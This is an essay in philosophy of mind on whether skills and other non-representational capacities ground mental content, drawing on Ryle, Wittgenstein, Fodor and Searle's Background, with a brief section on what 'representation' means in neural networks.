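# Non-representational capacities as the ground of mental representation, in minds and in neural networks

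## What representation, capacity and ground mean

A mental representation is a state of mind that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Beliefs, perceptions and memories are the usual examples. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality and the states that have it intentional states, which include far more than intentions to act. The puzzle about such states is old. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without the iron or gold, and the modern discussion usually starts with the psychologist Franz Brentano, who in 1874 made "direction toward an object" the distinguishing feature of the mental. Brentano's criterion leaves open how a state inside a body can be about something outside it. Many philosophers hold that this is possible only because the state's owner has capacities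 that do not themselves represent anything, such as skills, powers to tell things apart, or functions that come from selection or learning. The thesis comes in several strengths, and it is easy to present an argument for a weak version as support for a strong one.

### A belief about milk

Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge. Her belief is true if there is and false if there isn't. She might also want there to be milk in the fridge, or fear that there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes a view on which believing, wanting and fearing are different relations to the same representation. If there is no milk, Anna's belief is false, but her desire is only unsatisfied.

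Anna's belief has a vehicle and a content. Something in her brain is different because she has this belief, and that physical state is the vehicle. The content is what she believes, which determines how things must be for the belief to be true. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, whatever a representation does in a cognitive process, it does because of the physical state that carries the content. Neural events get Anna to the kitchen, and they would get her there even if the milk were gone. The vehicle also need not resemble what it represents, so nothing in her head has to be white or cold.

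Egan's own example is a device that adds. Two of its physical states together cause a third. If the states are paired with numbers in the right way, then whenever the first two stand for 2 and 3, the one they cause stands for 5. An engineer could describe all these transitions without mentioning numbers. The people who build and use a pocket calculator supply the pairing, but nobody seems to do that for Anna.

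### Why error is the test

Many things carry information without representing anything in the way Anna's belief does. Twelve rings in a stump indicate that the tree lived for twelve years, and smoke indicates fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this "natural meaning" and notes that it "does not generate falsity". If smoke means fire in this sense, there was a fire. Suppose a twelve-year-old tree added no ring in a year of bad drought, and a forester counts eleven rings and concludes that it was eleven years old. The mistake is in the forester's conclusion and not in the rings. Nothing in the tree reads the rings, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and nothing in it makes eleven the wrong number.

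A thermometer is a harder case. If a fridge thermometer shows 4 degrees when the air is at 9, the reading is wrong, but only by the standard of the people who marked the scale and rely on it. Without them, the thermometer is just a column of liquid whose height depends on the temperature and, in a faulty instrument, on a bubble in the glass. Philosophers say that the thermometer's meaning is derived, like that of a percent sign or a stop sign. They usually take the content of thoughts to be underived, because people could think about stopping before there were any conventions about stop signs.

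A crude theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, shows why it is hard to say where the standard for a thought comes from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents this as a toy theory that nobody has ever endorsed, and applies it to a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red bulb, which both cause the same state. The state then means something like "red, or white and lit by a red bulb", and it is correct both times. Similarly, an empty carton in the fridge door might produce Anna's belief as surely as a full one, so the theory gives the belief the content "there is milk or an empty carton in there", and she is not mistaken. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. A related problem is that light from the carton, the image on her retina and activity in her optic nerve also help cause the belief, and the theory gives no reason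 to pick the milk over any of them as what the belief represents.

Egan concludes that, in general, a state has determinate content if and only if it can be in error. If a theory does not specify which condition a state has to meet, there is no basis for saying that the state failed to meet it. One obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. But this requires a standard for which conditions are normal, and if scientists set it to suit their purposes, the result is a theory of what the state represents for scientists. Those who appeal to capacities try to find the standard in the creature itself.

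### Capacities and their neighbours

These terms overlap in ordinary speech, and *disposition* is the broadest. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it, and it does not succeed at anything when it breaks. People have dispositions too, and *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a tendency to get angry when provoked, which nobody would normally call an ability.

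A *capacity* is a repeatable power to do something, and its exercise can go well or badly. Schellenberg's example in *Perceptual Capacities* is the capacity to discriminate red from other colours, which a person employs in seeing the red of an apple. She holds that people also employ such capacities in illusion and hallucination, where the exercise goes badly. Someone who rolls a six was able to roll one, in a thin sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes, but she lacks the capacity to roll sixes because she can't do it again on demand.

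Serving in tennis is a *skill*. A trained player without a racket cannot serve now, but she still has the general ability to serve. Philosophers who treat skills as a special kind of ability tend to add that a skill takes practice, or that its owner can adjust what she does to suit her goals. Others think that a skill is knowledge of certain propositions. If they are right, a skill has content from the start and cannot be a non-representational ground.

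A *function* is what something is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise can be useful to a doctor, but only pumping is the heart's function. Functions differ from capacities. A badly damaged heart malfunctions because it has lost the capacity to pump, while pumping is still its function. Functions appeal to theorists of content because they set a standard that a thing can fail to meet.

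A capacity is non-representational when one can say what it is to have and exercise it, including what counts as success, without ascribing any content to its owner. Without the condition on success, the test would be too easy to pass, because if people are physical things, everything they can do, including long division, has some description in terms of cells and ions. Sorting red apples from green ones seems to pass, since success is having the red apples in one crate and the green ones in the other. Long division seems to fail, or at least doesn't obviously pass, since success there means reaching the right answer to a question.

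Anna has the ability to represent milk, but that ability can't ground representation. Exercising it successfully consists in being in a state that is about milk, and the theory set out to explain how a state can be about milk. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of linguistic meaning has the same limit when it is used to explain minds. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance through the speaker's intention to produce an effect in an audience. This may be a good account of utterances, but it takes the content of the intention for granted.

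An account can bring in content less openly. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, mentions the idea that believing something amounts to a disposition to act appropriately when the occasion arises. When Anna wants milk in her tea, going to the fridge is appropriate. But if it is appropriate only because it suits someone who thinks there is milk there, the account has used the belief's content to describe the disposition. The traditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something just in case she would do it if she tried, raises a similar worry. Trying to serve is directed at serving, so it looks like an intentional state itself. That analysis has many critics, and people don't ordinarily tell red from green by trying. Still, anyone who wants to base representation on skills needs some answer to this worry.

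### Three strengths of the thesis

The ground of a fact is what makes it the case. If three people are in a room, the number of people there is odd in virtue of being three. The caretaker who unlocked the door helped cause the situation, and the room had to have a floor, but neither fact makes the number odd. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea frames the problem of content in these terms, asking what makes something a representation and in virtue of what it has its content. Fodor, in a passage that Egan quotes, was blunter: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else."

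The weakest version of the thesis is the *causal claim* that non-representational capacities help produce and sustain representations. Anna formed her belief by looking, and she could not have looked without being able to focus her eyes and hold her head steady. Probably no one would deny the claim in general, but particular instances can be tested. If someone who had never had a given capacity acquired and kept beliefs just as other people do, that capacity would not be a necessary cause of representation. The general claim would be false if beliefs could arise and persist without any such capacities.

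The *determinacy claim*, that without such capacities a state would have no definite content, is more controversial. Anna has never considered whether her belief would be true if only three drops were left at the bottom of the carton. On this view, her practical familiarity with cartons and breakfasts helps to settle the matter, and without any capacities of that sort her belief would not divide the possible states of the fridge into those that make it true and those that make it false. John Searle's thesis of the Background is a claim of this kind. Ratcliffe's *Realism, Biologism and 'The Background'* summarizes it as the thesis that intentional states require a set of non-intentional capacities in order to function. One clear case of a state with determinate content in an owner who had no such capacities would refute the determinacy claim. So would a proof that further representations,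 such as a stored list of rules about what counts as milk, could settle the content on their own. Even if the claim is true, the capacities may be only a precondition for determinate content rather than its ground.

The *constitution claim* is that for a state to have its content just is for its owner to have or use certain capacities. Only this claim offers a ground in the full sense. Schellenberg makes a claim of this kind about perception: "employing perceptual capacities constitutes perceptual states". The constitution claim can fail in more ways than the others. It is false if two creatures could have all the same non-representational capacities, use them in the same way in the same surroundings, and yet represent different things. It is also false if the capacities fit several contents equally well, since something else must then determine which content the state has. Egan raises this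 objection to theories based on functions, arguing that indeterminate functions cannot yield determinate contents. The claim fails as an explanation if nobody can describe the capacities without mentioning content. If it is meant to cover all content, any counterexample to the determinacy claim would count against it too. But evidence for a weaker claim does not support the constitution claim. Anna's need to focus her eyes is no evidence that her belief consists in focusing them, or in anything of the kind.

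### Whole persons, their parts, and notes on the fridge

Anna believes that there is milk, but her visual cortex does not believe anything in the ordinary sense. Many neuroscientists would still say that activity in V4, one of its areas, represents the colour of what she sees. Philosophers call states of the whole person or animal "personal-level" and states of its parts "subpersonal". Theories of content differ over which of these they are about. Openshaw and Weksler note in *Perceptual capacitism* that Schellenberg's capacitism concerns personal-level capacities. Many of the functions in theories of content belong to parts, as the function of pumping blood belongs to the heart.

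The distinction complicates the test for a non-representational capacity, because the test rules out only content ascribed to the capacity's owner. Anna reaches for the carton without thinking about her arm, and perhaps she represents nothing at all in doing so. Yet according to Egan, scientists who study motor control treat structures in the nervous system as representing the positions of nearby objects and changes in joint angles. Both descriptions could be correct. Something in Anna's brain may therefore represent her elbow even if she need not think about it, and finding such a state would not show that she was thinking about her elbow.

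Mental representations are also only one kind of representation. Maps, road signs and a fridge note with the word "milk" on it all represent something. The note has no capacities and needs none, as long as someone who has them can read it. The theses above concern mental representation. Most causal theorists explain mental representation first and then treat language as deriving its meaning from thought. They do this partly because infants appear to represent things before they speak or understand a language, and because creatures with minds appear to have evolved before systems of communication.

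### Neural networks and a looser word

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function to produce its *activation*. For example, with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. A common choice of function turns every negative number into 0, so the activation is 0. Current networks add more elaborate steps to this core calculation. The weights typically start out random, so the output is useless at first. During *training*, a program feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from a target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would narrow the gap. For a language model, the target is typically the next word, or piece of a word, in a text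 that someone wrote. After many rounds, the engineers usually freeze the weights, which last from one input to the next, while the activations change with every new sentence or picture. Either might be a vehicle of content, though most of the discussion is about activations.

Researchers in machine learning call almost any pattern of activations a "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of the word into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This is the usual sense in machine learning, where any function of the data counts as a representation of the data unless it is constant. Level 2 also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. Level 3 requires that the system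 actually use the information.

Baker and colleagues do not think the loose use is a mistake, since it lets researchers study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling a philosophical argument. But it does not allow for error. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes, who at first reaches left for things on her right. Level 1 does not count this as misrepresentation, because her visual states still depend on the scene as reliably as anybody else's and carry as much information about it. Level 1 also does not settle what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once.

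The same holds for a network. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations, and uses it to detect a pattern that regularly accompanies sentences about milk. The pattern is then a representation at Level 1. If it also occurs with a sentence about white paint, either the correlation with milk is a little weaker than she thought, or the pattern actually correlates with white liquids. To call its occurrence with white paint a mistake by the network, she would need a standard of correctness, which the correlation does not provide.

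## The regress argument for abilities beneath rules and interpretations

It is unclear whether Anna's belief that there is milk in the fridge is true if only three drops are left in the carton. Adopting a rule that there is milk only if there is enough for a cup of tea does not settle the question, because she still has to apply the rule, and someone can ask what counts as enough. The regress argument generalizes this difficulty. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, finds the argument as far back as Schopenhauer and illustrates it with an instruction manual. To follow the manual, a person has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If she always needed instructions for such things, she would also need instructions for applying those instructions, and so on without end, so she could never start the task.

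In premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that applying a representation always requires a further representation of how to apply it.
2. The further representation makes no difference to what happens unless someone or something applies it as well.
3. Then applying any representation would depend on applying another, and so on without end, and nothing could ever apply a representation.
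4. But people do apply representations, for instance when they follow recipes and signposts.
5. So people apply some representations without a further representation of how to do so, and something other than a representation does the applying.

The regress is a problem because each application would depend on another. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who made the argument famous, compared it to borrowing. If nobody has any money to begin with, nobody can get a loan, and making the chain of lenders longer or bending it into a circle doesn't help. Other endless series can be harmless. Every whole number has a successor, and perhaps a person can believe infinitely many things about numbers at once. Step 5 claims only that every chain of applications has to end somewhere, so different chains could end in quite different things.

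### The Tortoise and the bad chess player

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

- A: if two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- B: two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to some third length.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it down, but points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E. Months later he is still writing, with about a thousand steps recorded and several million to go.

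The Tortoise accepts every statement Achilles offers but doesn't draw the conclusion, and each statement he adds is only another premise. Inferring is something a reasoner does with premises, so adding a premise cannot replace that act.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) retells the story with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise, and concludes that knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation. He uses the same reasoning against what he calls the intellectualist view, on which an act is intelligent only because the agent considers propositions about how to act. Ryle imagines a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim she can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but still plays badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may think of it but not see how it applies to the position.

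Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, divides the problem into choosing a maxim and fitting it to the case. A man about to swim out to someone drowning might recall a moral principle, but he might also recall a recipe, and something has to explain why he thinks of what is relevant. Even the right principle is general and cannot specify every detail of his situation. If choosing and fitting it well required a prior act of reflection, he would have to perform that act well too, which would require yet another.

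Ryle's conclusion is about what makes an act intelligent, and its implications for representation are less clear. He does not think that just any mechanism can end the regress. A good clock keeps time and a trained circus seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but neither counts as intelligent for Ryle, because they meet standards without applying them. A skilled person is ready to notice and correct her lapses, and she is "trying to get things right". That description may well ascribe content to her, since trying to get something right means aiming at something. Know-how as Ryle describes it might therefore fail the test for a non-representational capacity, even if he is right that no inner recitation of rules has to precede the act.

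### Adding 2

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a version of the argument that concerns correctness more directly. A pupil has learned to continue simple number series, and his teacher has checked his work up to 1000. When she asks him to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he is baffled, because he thinks he has gone on in the same way as before.

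The teacher could explain that "add 2" means "write the next number but one". But the pupil may understand the explanation just as he understood the order, so that past 1000 it too calls for 1004. Suppose she then gives him a table that doesn't mention adding at all:

| Last digit | Change it to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 0, and carry 1 |

For 1000 the last digit is 0, so the table gives 1002. The pupil finds the 0 but takes the entry one row down, so he writes 1004, and then 1008 by the same method. The teacher can draw an arrow across each row, but the pupil has to know how to follow an arrow. Wittgenstein mentions a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist, and such a person would need to have arrows explained too.

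An ordinary pupil looks along the row and writes 2. Nobody gave her a rule for looking along rows, and if someone had, she would have needed some way of following that rule too. In sections 198 to 201 Wittgenstein argues that interpretations cannot by themselves fix what a rule requires, because any continuation agrees with the rule on some interpretation. If rules depended on interpretations alone, nobody could follow or break one. He infers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people display it in what they do from case to case. He suggests that it comes from training, in a line that Julia Tanney quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*: "I have been trained to react to this sign in a particular way". He then considers the objection that training only explains how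 the reaction came about. He replies that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts, and social accounts of content take up that reply.

Carroll's Tortoise never draws the conclusion, while Wittgenstein's pupil readily continues the series but gets it wrong. The two cases raise different questions. The first is what leads a person given "1000" and "add 2" to write any number at all, and the second is what makes 1002 the right number to write. Answering the first need not answer the second. The second matters more for a theory of content, because a state that cannot be in error has no determinate content.

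John Searle extends the argument from rules to intentional states in general. On his view, a belief or an intention determines what would satisfy it only given some way of taking it. If further beliefs are used to spell out that way of taking it, they too must be taken in some way, and so on. *Intentionality and Perception* (Jafarov 2019) lists this regress among Searle's motivations for the Background, together with considerations about physical skills.

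Premise 1 is open to doubt when the argument is extended from signs to thoughts. Anna sees a signpost and has to work out how to read it, but she doesn't come across her own beliefs in that way. Someone could therefore accept the argument for signs and deny that thoughts need to be applied at all. Searle's version needs a separate reason to think that the content of a thought, like the words on a sign, leaves open what would satisfy it.

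### Fodor's elementary operations

Fodor's 1968 paper *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* defends the sort of explanation that Ryle attacked. Stich and Nichols describe it as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of how knowledge that an agent cannot consciously access could guide her behaviour. To explain how people tie their shoes, Fodor imagines a little man in the head who looks up a pamphlet on tying shoes and follows its instructions. The natural objection is that the little man will need a little man of his own. In a passage that Pasanek (2011) reproduces, Fodor answers that the little man is only a temporary stand-in for psychological faculties that apply the information about shoes. He admits that he knows of no correct theory that specifies these faculties, but he says that the instructions are what explain the behaviour.

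Fodor answers the regress by breaking complicated instructions into simpler ones until he reaches elementary operations, which the nervous system simply performs. The table for adding 2 shows how this could work. Changing the last digit consists of finding a row and copying an entry. Finding a row consists of comparing the digit with one mark after another until one matches. A computer compares two marks using switches whose wiring makes them open or close without further instructions.

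Fodor also noticed that the regress could start again with adverbs. If there were separate instructions for speaking Latin well, there would have to be others for speaking Latin well *well*, and so on. In another passage that Pasanek reproduces, Fodor concludes that the little man owns a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it fluently. A fluent speaker does the same thing as a halting one, only better. This is close to Ryle's view that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner.

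If Fodor is right, Ryle's regress does not rule out that inner instructions guide intelligent behaviour. But Fodor has not refuted the argument in the numbered premises. He accepts its conclusion and suggests what might apply the instructions. His remaining disagreement with Ryle is largely about how many representations there are before the regress stops.

In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Tanney objects to stopping the regress with a mechanism. She asks why anyone needed to posit an inner state if it can lead to the appropriate act without any intelligence in how it does so. A decent answer is that a stored state can explain something that a machine's elementary operations alone do not. A machine that can compare and copy digits will add 2 or add 4 depending on which table it stores. Replacing the table changes the output, although the elementary operations stay the same.

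Tanney also objects that thinking is something people do well or badly, and that it is unclear whether a mechanized process is still thinking. This objection seems to me harder to answer from an engineer's standpoint.

 

A worn switch could make a machine computing the series write 1004 after 1000, and the switch would still follow the laws of physics. Calling 1004 a mistake requires a standard, which comes from the computer's designers and users rather than its wiring. Elementary operations can therefore explain how the pupil gets from 1000 to some next number, but not what makes 1002 correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor conceded in 1975 that he would be "in trouble" if it were a mistake to give mechanistic answers to what Ryle considered conceptual questions.

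### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) defend a new form of intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition. On Stanley's account in *Know How* (2011), someone who knows how to swim knows the answer to "How could you swim?" She knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the regress argument against this view with two premises. The first is that whenever a person does something, she employs her knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whenever she employs knowledge of a proposition, she contemplates that proposition. If knowing how is knowing a proposition, then doing anything requires contemplating a proposition. Contemplating that proposition is itself something she does, so it requires contemplating another, and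 so on without end.

Stanley and Williamson reply that the premise about doing things is false if it covers everything a person does. A clown who tumbles on purpose employs his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. So the premise must be restricted to intentional actions, including intentional contemplation. A driver who brakes at a red light employs her knowledge that the light is red, but she need not intentionally contemplate that proposition. If she contemplates it unintentionally, she needs no know-how to do so, and the regress stops. The premise about contemplation is also doubtful. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leave a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing, without considering the proposition that this opens the door.

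This seems right about the version that requires contemplation. In *Against Intellectualism* (2005), Alva Noë doesn't defend Ryle's own argument either, although he thinks a similar one succeeds. One attempt drops contemplation and assumes only that employing knowledge of a proposition requires knowing how to employ it. Stanley answers that if employing knowledge is an action that requires know-how, employing know-how should be one too, and Ryle then faces the same regress. A defender of Ryle can reply that a skilled person exercises her know-how in the act itself and needs no separate act of employing it. But an intellectualist can likewise deny that employing knowledge of a proposition takes a separate act.

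Brian Weatherson's 2017 version concerns intelligent performances, whether or not they are intentional. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot when reversing may show intelligence without having intended to remember. Recalling one piece of knowledge rather than another can also be more or less intelligent, as with Ryle's rescuer and the recipe. If every intelligent performance manifests know-how, and know-how is knowledge of a proposition, then using that knowledge intelligently requires more knowledge, and the regress returns.

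Intellectualists can answer that "manifests" has two meanings. A performance may be guided by know-how, or it may only be evidence of it, as the rings in a stump are evidence of the tree's age. Remembering the blind spot could then be evidence of know-how without being guided by any further knowledge. This stops the regress, but only by allowing that some intelligent performances are not guided by further knowledge, which is much of what Ryle wanted to show.

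Stanley's answer to Carroll's puzzle has a similar drawback. He suggests that a pupil who accepts "if p then q" and p, but has no tendency to conclude q, doesn't really understand "if". On this view, grasping certain contents requires a disposition to infer, which is not a further premise. This would link content to capacities more directly than the regress itself does, but it depends on a controversial theory of meaning, which Williamson and others have criticized.

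Intellectualists must also explain why a person can know the relevant proposition and be unable to act on it. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, truly, that this is a way she could swim too. The beginner believes him and may now know a proposition about how to swim, but she would still sink. Many intellectualists respond that she doesn't grasp the proposition in a practical way. Critics such as John Koethe suspect that "in a practical way" just means "in the way of someone who knows how".

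Carlotta Pavese tries to make the idea more precise by comparing practical ways of grasping a task to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest parts a given system can execute, called primitive operations, and combines them in ways that are also primitive for that system. To represent swimming practically is to represent it through instructions one can carry out, and a beginner has no such representation. But in Pavese's account, as in Fodor's, the instructions end in operations that the system can perform without further instructions. So the numbered argument can still be sound even if knowing how to swim is knowing a proposition.

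### What could stop the regress

The regress argument requires only that the chain end in something that happens without a representation being consulted. Nearly everything in nature meets that condition, so the argument establishes very little about what that something is. It could be a trained bodily reaction, a custom the person has grown into, a process in her brain that she could never become aware of, or a computer's hardwired operations.

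The regress argument supports the causal claim more firmly than the other two versions of the thesis, because nobody can use a rule, a map or a stored instruction unless something carries it out without further instructions. It supports the determinacy claim only through the question about correctness, and only if we assume that thoughts, like signs, can be taken in more than one way and that something does settle their content. A sceptic could reject the second assumption, agreeing with Wittgenstein that interpretations don't settle what "add 2" requires past 1000 and concluding that nothing does.

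The regress alone does not support the constitution claim. A pocket calculator that adds 2 has circuits that end its chain of instructions, yet its states get their content from the people who use it. If the pupil's thoughts have their content in virtue of her capacities, that must be because her capacities supply a standard of correctness that the calculator's circuits do not.

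## Searle's Background and the meaning of sentences and thoughts

The philosopher John Searle first proposed his thesis of the Background as a claim about language. He argued in *Literal meaning* (1978) that a sentence's literal meaning generally applies only relative to background assumptions, rejecting the common view that each sentence has a literal meaning independent of any context. He later extended the claim to beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) gives its most general form: all representation "only succeeds in representing given a set of nonrepresentational capacities".

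This is the determinacy claim plus the claim that the very same belief might have different truth conditions if Anna's capacities were different. Critics have mostly attacked the second claim, which is much easier to defend for sentences than for beliefs.

### Conditions of satisfaction, the Network and the Background

The *conditions of satisfaction* of a mental state or an utterance are what must be the case for it to succeed by its own standard. Anna's belief that there is milk in the fridge succeeds if there is milk there, and her order to a waiter succeeds if the waiter does what she asked. Searle uses the term to cover truth, fulfilment and obedience.

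According to Searle, a mental state has conditions of satisfaction only in relation to other mental states. His example in *The Background* (1983), a chapter of his book *Intentionality*, is a man who forms the intention to run for President of the United States. The man would normally believe that the country is a republic and that two major parties compete in its elections, and he would want his party's nomination and people's votes. He could perhaps lack any one of these beliefs and desires, but without some such collection, nothing in his mind would be an intention to run for President. Searle calls the collection the *Network*. Routledge's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes the Network as a mainstream idea and the further claim about a Background of skills as less widely held.

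Searle makes that further claim because he thinks even a complete Network would leave the conditions of satisfaction open. Suppose he wants to eat a good meal at a local restaurant. He could list his beliefs that there are restaurants nearby, that they serve meals, and that customers pay for the meals and eat them there. The list would still not settle what counts as eating, as a meal or as a restaurant. Wittgenstein imagined a picture of a man walking up a hill, which could also show a man sliding down it backwards. Searle thinks that beliefs and desires are like this picture, and that people's capacities lead them to take it one way.

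Searle divides these capacities into a *deep Background*, which is common to all human beings, and a *local Background*, which consists of the practices of a particular culture. A reader of Proust's description of a dinner at the Guermantes' may find parts of it puzzling because she doesn't share the customs of that world. But she takes it for granted that the guests did not stuff the food into their ears. Searle thinks that the deep Background makes translation possible, though differences in local Background make it difficult. He also separates knowing how to do things from knowing how things are, but he admits that the two are hard to keep apart, because knowing how to chop wood requires taking it for granted that an axe made of butter won't work.

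Searle denies that the Background is a system of rules because, by the regress argument, rules need something to apply them. He also denies that the Background makes reality relative. Different capacities would change how people represent the world without changing the world itself.

### Cutting the grass and cutting the cake

The main argument for the Background concerns ordinary sentences. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, uses the name "Determination View" for the view Searle opposes, that the meaning of a sentence determines what would make it true once it is clear what words like "I" and "now" refer to. Searle (1980), in *The Background of Meaning*, argues that meaning does this only given assumptions and practices that cannot be represented as part of the meaning.

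Searle's best-known example is the word "cut". If Anna's neighbour tells her to cut the grass and she stabs it with a knife, or tells her to cut the cake and she runs over it with a lawnmower, she has not done what he asked. Yet "cut" seems to have the same meaning in both orders. To support this, Searle imagines a company announcing a device that cuts grass, cake, cloth and skin. Nobody would find the sentence odd, but adding "salaries" to the list would turn it into a bad joke, because cutting a salary is a metaphor.

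What counts as obeying the order depends on practice. In a place where people slice turf into strips and sell it to customers who want a lawn in a hurry, Anna could obey the order to cut the grass by slicing it. The argument can be set out like this:

1. "Cut" has the same literal meaning in "Cut the grass" and "Cut the cake".
2. What counts as cutting differs between the two orders, and it can differ for the same order between two communities.
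3. So the literal meaning of the order does not determine its conditions of satisfaction.
4. Further sentences cannot complete the order, because each of them depends on assumptions in the same way.
5. So something other than the meanings of sentences helps to determine what would satisfy the order.

Searle defends the fourth step with a restaurant order. He asks for a steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted that the waiter won't bring it encased in concrete, deliver it to his house or stuff it into his pockets. He could rule these out in the order, but the possible misunderstandings are endless, and each addition can itself be misunderstood. If he asks for the steak on a plate on the table in front of him, the waiter could serve it under a locked steel cover. So however much he adds, the words alone get no closer to determining what would count as carrying out the order.

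Some sentences seem to have no conditions of satisfaction. People know what "cut" and "mountain" mean, but someone given the order "Go cut that mountain" would not know what to do. Searle points out that we could easily invent a practice that would give the order a definite sense. The words are familiar and the grammar is correct, so he concludes that only the practice is missing.

If the argument works, it supports the determinacy claim for sentences. But it does not show that whatever settles what a sentence leaves open is non-representational. Anna's beliefs about lawns are not sentences, and they might settle it. To rule them out, Searle has to assume that beliefs need applying just as sentences do.

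### Other ways to fill the gap

Searle considers a reply that Recanati suggested but does not accept. According to this reply, the method makes no difference to whether something has been cut. A person who drives a lawnmower over a cake has cut the cake, and her neighbour is surprised only because he expected a knife. Similarly, the right answer to "Go cut that mountain" would be "How do you want me to cut it?" Literal meaning would then determine conditions of satisfaction by itself, and people's expectations would only add detail.

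Searle calls this a powerful argument and gives two answers. First, he says that if the sentence only lacked detail, adding more sentences should bring it closer to completeness, but it doesn't. Second, he argues that if meaning were independent of assumptions, people could apply it whatever they assumed. But most uses of "cut" presuppose that some objects are solid and that instruments can penetrate them by pressure. He says this presupposition is not part of the meaning, because the invention of laser cutters did not change what the word means. However, perhaps "cut" always had a general meaning, such as dividing something in a controlled way, and pressure was an expectation based on the tools of the time, in which case the example supports his opponent.

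The philosopher Emma Borg defends a developed view of this kind, which Beyer discusses in *Meaning, Context, and Background* (2015). For Borg, anyone who knows the words and the grammar knows that "John cut the sun" is true just in case John stands in the cutting relation to the sun. The sentence is false if nothing John does affects the sun, and true if he severs its mass. Beyer answers that if John caused an explosion that broke the sun in half, he still would not have cut it. He doubts that there is a single relation for the verb to denote. Opening one's hand is a bodily movement, while opening a door is a more complex action that involves such movements, yet one can say without punning that Bill opened his hand and the door.

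Context can supply a speaker for "I" because "I" comes with a simple rule for finding the person it refers to. Beyer cites a discussion of "red" that makes it hard to imagine a similar rule by which context could supply what is missing for most words. A red bird has mostly red feathers, and it would still really be red if it were painted white. A red table needs only a red upper surface, which may be paint, and a red watermelon is red on the inside. Including the speaker's intentions in the context doesn't help if the hearer is supposed to use the context to find out those intentions.

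Linguists who study conversation often appeal to inference instead. "I have had breakfast" normally conveys that the speaker has had breakfast today, and hearers might work this out from what people usually have reason to say. Searle agrees that the words don't specify the day, but he thinks their meaning doesn't even determine that the speaker ate the breakfast, rather than gave birth to it, as in "I have had twins." To rule out the strange reading by inference, a hearer would need premises about breakfasts, and Searle would ask how the hearer applies those premises. He also doubts that people usually make such inferences. Similarly, people who look at a tree from the front see a tree without first inferring that it has a back.

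Recanati's own account gives up the idea that the meaning of a word is a condition for applying it. A child hears people use a word in particular situations and applies it to new situations that resemble them, and adults correct her when the resemblance is of the wrong sort. Which resemblances matter varies with the occasion. Recanati illustrates this with the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on judgements of similarity. People judge Austria to be more like Sweden than Hungary when the fourth country under consideration is Poland, but more like Hungary than Sweden when it is Norway. Including Poland makes the political division of Cold War Europe stand out, while including Norway draws attention to what the Scandinavian countries share.

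This explains Searle's cases without a list of assumptions. Children learn "on" from situations that all involve gravity. Nobody mentions gravity because it is always there, but someone who imagines a cat and a mat floating in space may be unsure whether the cat is on the mat. The account also leaves room for non-representational capacities, since the regress argument applies to any rule about which similarities matter. Recanati agrees with Searle that words need interpretation and that practical abilities matter to thought, but doubts that one fact explains the other.

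### From sentences to thoughts

Searle's argument about "cut" concerns sentences, and he concedes that the only "argument" he can offer for extending it to thoughts is that doing so preserves a natural intuition. Someone who believes that Sally cut the cake seems to believe exactly what the sentence "Sally cut the cake" literally means. If the sentence's truth conditions depend on a Background, then so do the belief's.

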